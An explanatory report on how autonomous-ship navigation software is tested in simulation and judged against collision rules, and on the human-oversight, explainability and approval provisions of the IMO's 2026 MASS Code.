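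Companies that sell AI lookout systems and navigation aids are well placed to collect service data because their equipment can record every encounter, but they also profit from good results. Suppose a seller reports that close encounters fell by 30% after ships installed its product. The product may have made the ships safer, or the ships may have moved to quieter routes. If a shipping company bought the system after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better even without it.

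A fairer test would be to fit the system to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar ships and have someone other than the seller count the close encounters. This would still measure the crew and the system together, so it would help a company decide whether to buy the system, but an officer couldn't learn from it how often the system overlooks small boats.

### Testing in simulation

Engineers can't steer a real ship at hundreds of tankers to see what its software does, so they do most of this testing in simulation. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe an automated method that Pedersen and colleagues proposed in 2020. It works in a loop:

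1. One program sets up an encounter by choosing the weather and each vessel's position, course and speed.
2. A simulator runs the encounter with the navigation software in control of its ship.
3. Another program, known as a test oracle, scores the result against rules such as the COLREGs.
4. A search program uses the scores to choose new encounters in areas where the software did badly.

If the software left too little room when the tanker slowed down, for example, the search would try more tankers that slow down.

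The number of possible encounters grows very quickly as vessels are added. If a tester tries the tanker at 12 bearings, 12 headings and 5 speeds, there are 720 encounters. Adding a ferry with the same choices brings the total to 518,400, and adding a fishing boat brings it to about 373 million. At one encounter a second, a single computer would need 12 minutes for the tanker alone, six days with the ferry and nearly 12 years with all three vessels. Varying the weather or introducing sensor faults would add still more encounters.

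Testers therefore have to decide when to stop. Vasanthan and colleagues describe a "long tail" of encounters. Some are likely within months of service, and testers must find those before the ship sails. Others might happen once in 100 years, and at some point testers accept the remaining risk. But if that rate is per ship, a fleet of 1,000 ships would have about ten such encounters a year.

Test results don't directly give the failure rate at sea either, because good testers deliberately search for hard cases. The software described earlier made sound proposals 99% of the time in open water and 80% of the time on the fishing ground. If testers ran half their encounters in each, it would fail 10.5% of them, although only about 2% of its proposals at sea were bad. To estimate performance at sea, testers have to weight each kind of encounter by how often ships meet it.

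A simulator can also leave out an important fault. If it gives the software every vessel's exact position, as in Jose and colleagues' study, testers will not discover that radar echoes from waves can hide a wooden boat, however many simulations they run. To test for this, they would have to model the radar and its errors, then check the model against a real radar at sea.

### Rules without numbers

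The oracle needs exact criteria, but the COLREGs use deliberately flexible terms, such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship", to suit many situations. To make the rules precise, some researchers translate them into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Others assign scores and penalties for how a ship behaves in an encounter with one other vessel.

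In either case, someone has to choose the thresholds. A tester might decide that "early" means at least 12 minutes before the closest approach and "substantial" means at least 30 degrees. A 28-degree turn made 15 minutes before the closest approach would fail, although many officers would be happy with it. If developers know the thresholds, they can tune their software to pass without improving how it navigates. An oracle that applied the rules strictly would also fail a ferry for giving way to a cruise ship, as ferry captains in some Norwegian waters customarily do.

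Regulators generally want an autonomous ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that human behaviour is hard to measure, so there is no clear baseline for that comparison. Accidents are also rare, which makes the comparison harder. As a hypothetical example, if conventional ships had one serious collision per 1,000 years of service, an autonomous fleet would need about 3,000 years of service without one to show that it was no worse, which would take a hundred ships 30 years.

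Their software would also change many times in those 30 years. Updates can alter a system's behaviour in ways developers find hard to predict, and some systems keep learning after approval. An officer's own experience can also go out of date, because two hundred good turns by last year's version are weaker evidence of how this year's version will behave.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify ships, proposed that each autonomous ship's official record state which software version the certificate covers and when an update calls for a new inspection (*Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6*, 2026). The forms that governments adopted a month later have no separate section for software versions, although a major update can still lead to an extra inspection.

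### What testers have to trust

Vasanthan and colleagues focus mainly on the people who run these tests. All four work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and so has a commercial interest in testing. They offer an argument, not an experiment, and didn't measure anyone's trust.

Vasanthan and colleagues argue that as software takes over a navigator's work, testers take on part of the navigator's responsibility. An automated process may run and score the encounters, but a person still sets it up, examines the results and tries individual cases by hand. Testers thereby learn what the system can and can't do, and can judge whether it deserves trust. They want better tools and methods to support testers in this work.

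Testers then face much the same problem as an officer on watch, because both supervise an automated process that is usually right. Testers can easily examine the encounters that the oracle marked as failures, but mistakes among those it passed are harder to find. If it passes 10,000 encounters, 50 of them wrongly, a tester who checks 100 at random has a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake. The tester would need to check about 600 for a 95% chance.

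Researchers could study this directly by planting known errors among the passed encounters and recording how many of them the testers find. They could also ask testers to rate their trust in the software and in the oracle separately, since a tester might rightly trust one and not the other.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

The IMO adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is voluntary, so it uses the word "should" in its provisions for ships and companies. It covers only cargo ships, which excludes Norway's automated car ferries and cruise ships like the Royal Majesty.

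Many cargo ships with advanced automation will also fall outside the Code. It applies where autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work the crew would otherwise do, and where the country that registers the ship (its flag state) considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship whose software only proposes turns to an officer may not qualify. The Code's definitions distinguish autonomous from remote operation, with or without people on board, and a ship can switch between these during a voyage. The definitions don't use the four degrees of autonomy, although Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, describes the Code as covering them.

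The Code has three main provisions on human oversight. The people in charge should be able to interpret the system's outputs, check its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, but the Code does not specify how much time is ample, and Vasanthan and colleagues include "ample time" among the phrases they consider hard to test. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of it.

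### Does the Code require explanations?

The IMO recommends that software be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes, but its Code defines neither word. The Code describes the aim as giving relevant staff an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. A company might meet that aim with training, a good manual and design records that an auditor can follow. The provision doesn't specifically call for software to display a reason for each turn.

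The chapter on alerts comes closer. Operators should be able to see, on request, at least the cause of an audible alert and information to help them decide what to do. But this explanation is available only for problems the system has detected, so it would not cover the undetected fishing boat.

The Code is more specific about status. Operators should get an alert when equipment fails in a way that affects autonomous functions, when a backup is lost, or when a critical system operates outside the conditions it was designed for. Such alerts could have prevented the Royal Majesty accident if the autopilot had detected that its GPS positions were no longer real.

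Another, less convincing provision would let operators verify the accuracy of the system's output through "timely indicators of task status". The Royal Majesty's display was such an indicator, and it showed the ship on track when it was not. To check accuracy, operators need information from outside the system, such as the view from the window or a separate sensor.

For remote operations centres, the IMO recommends that operators know:

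- the state of the connection to the ship
- which systems they can control, and who has control at the moment
- when the ship or the centre leaves its approved operating conditions

Only one location should be able to exercise control at a time. This would make clear who is in control at any moment, but seafarers and remote operators disagree about whether that should be the ship or the shore. Remote operators should be at least as qualified as the existing international convention requires seafarers to be. The Code sets no general limit on how many ships one person may supervise, but under it, adding a second ship to a centre may mean reviewing the approval.

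### Approval and its limits

Under the Code, developers have to plan tests that include unexpected inputs, system faults and the ship's fallback states, which are the safe conditions it enters when it can no longer operate normally. Simulation can supplement full-scale tests but shouldn't replace them. Remote operators should also take part in realistic scenarios before the ship gets its certificate. Developers can use these scenarios to find out whether operators notice the system's errors, though the Code doesn't specify how many they should catch.

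Each certificate comes with a record of the ship's limits, which may be the most useful document for deciding how far to trust the automation. It can specify the worst visibility, the highest waves or the most ships within six miles in which the autonomous functions may operate. An officer who read that the approval excluded rough seas on fishing grounds would know to take over in those conditions. But the record doesn't have to state how often the system fails within its limits, so she still couldn't tell a system that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

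### From voluntary to binding rules

The IMO plans to turn the Code into binding rules, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee re-establishes a working group to design an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code, using results from that phase |
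| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

Governments could use the experience-building phase to collect the service data that officers and regulators lack. The voluntary Code already recommends that ships log their automated decisions in enough detail to reconstruct them, keep the logs for at least 30 days and give them to authorities on request. That is long enough to investigate an accident, but a fault that appears once every few years will show up only if someone combines logs from many ships over a long period. The working group could ask companies to submit their logs routinely, along with the number of encounters in each kind of water and the vessels that people saw but the software missed.
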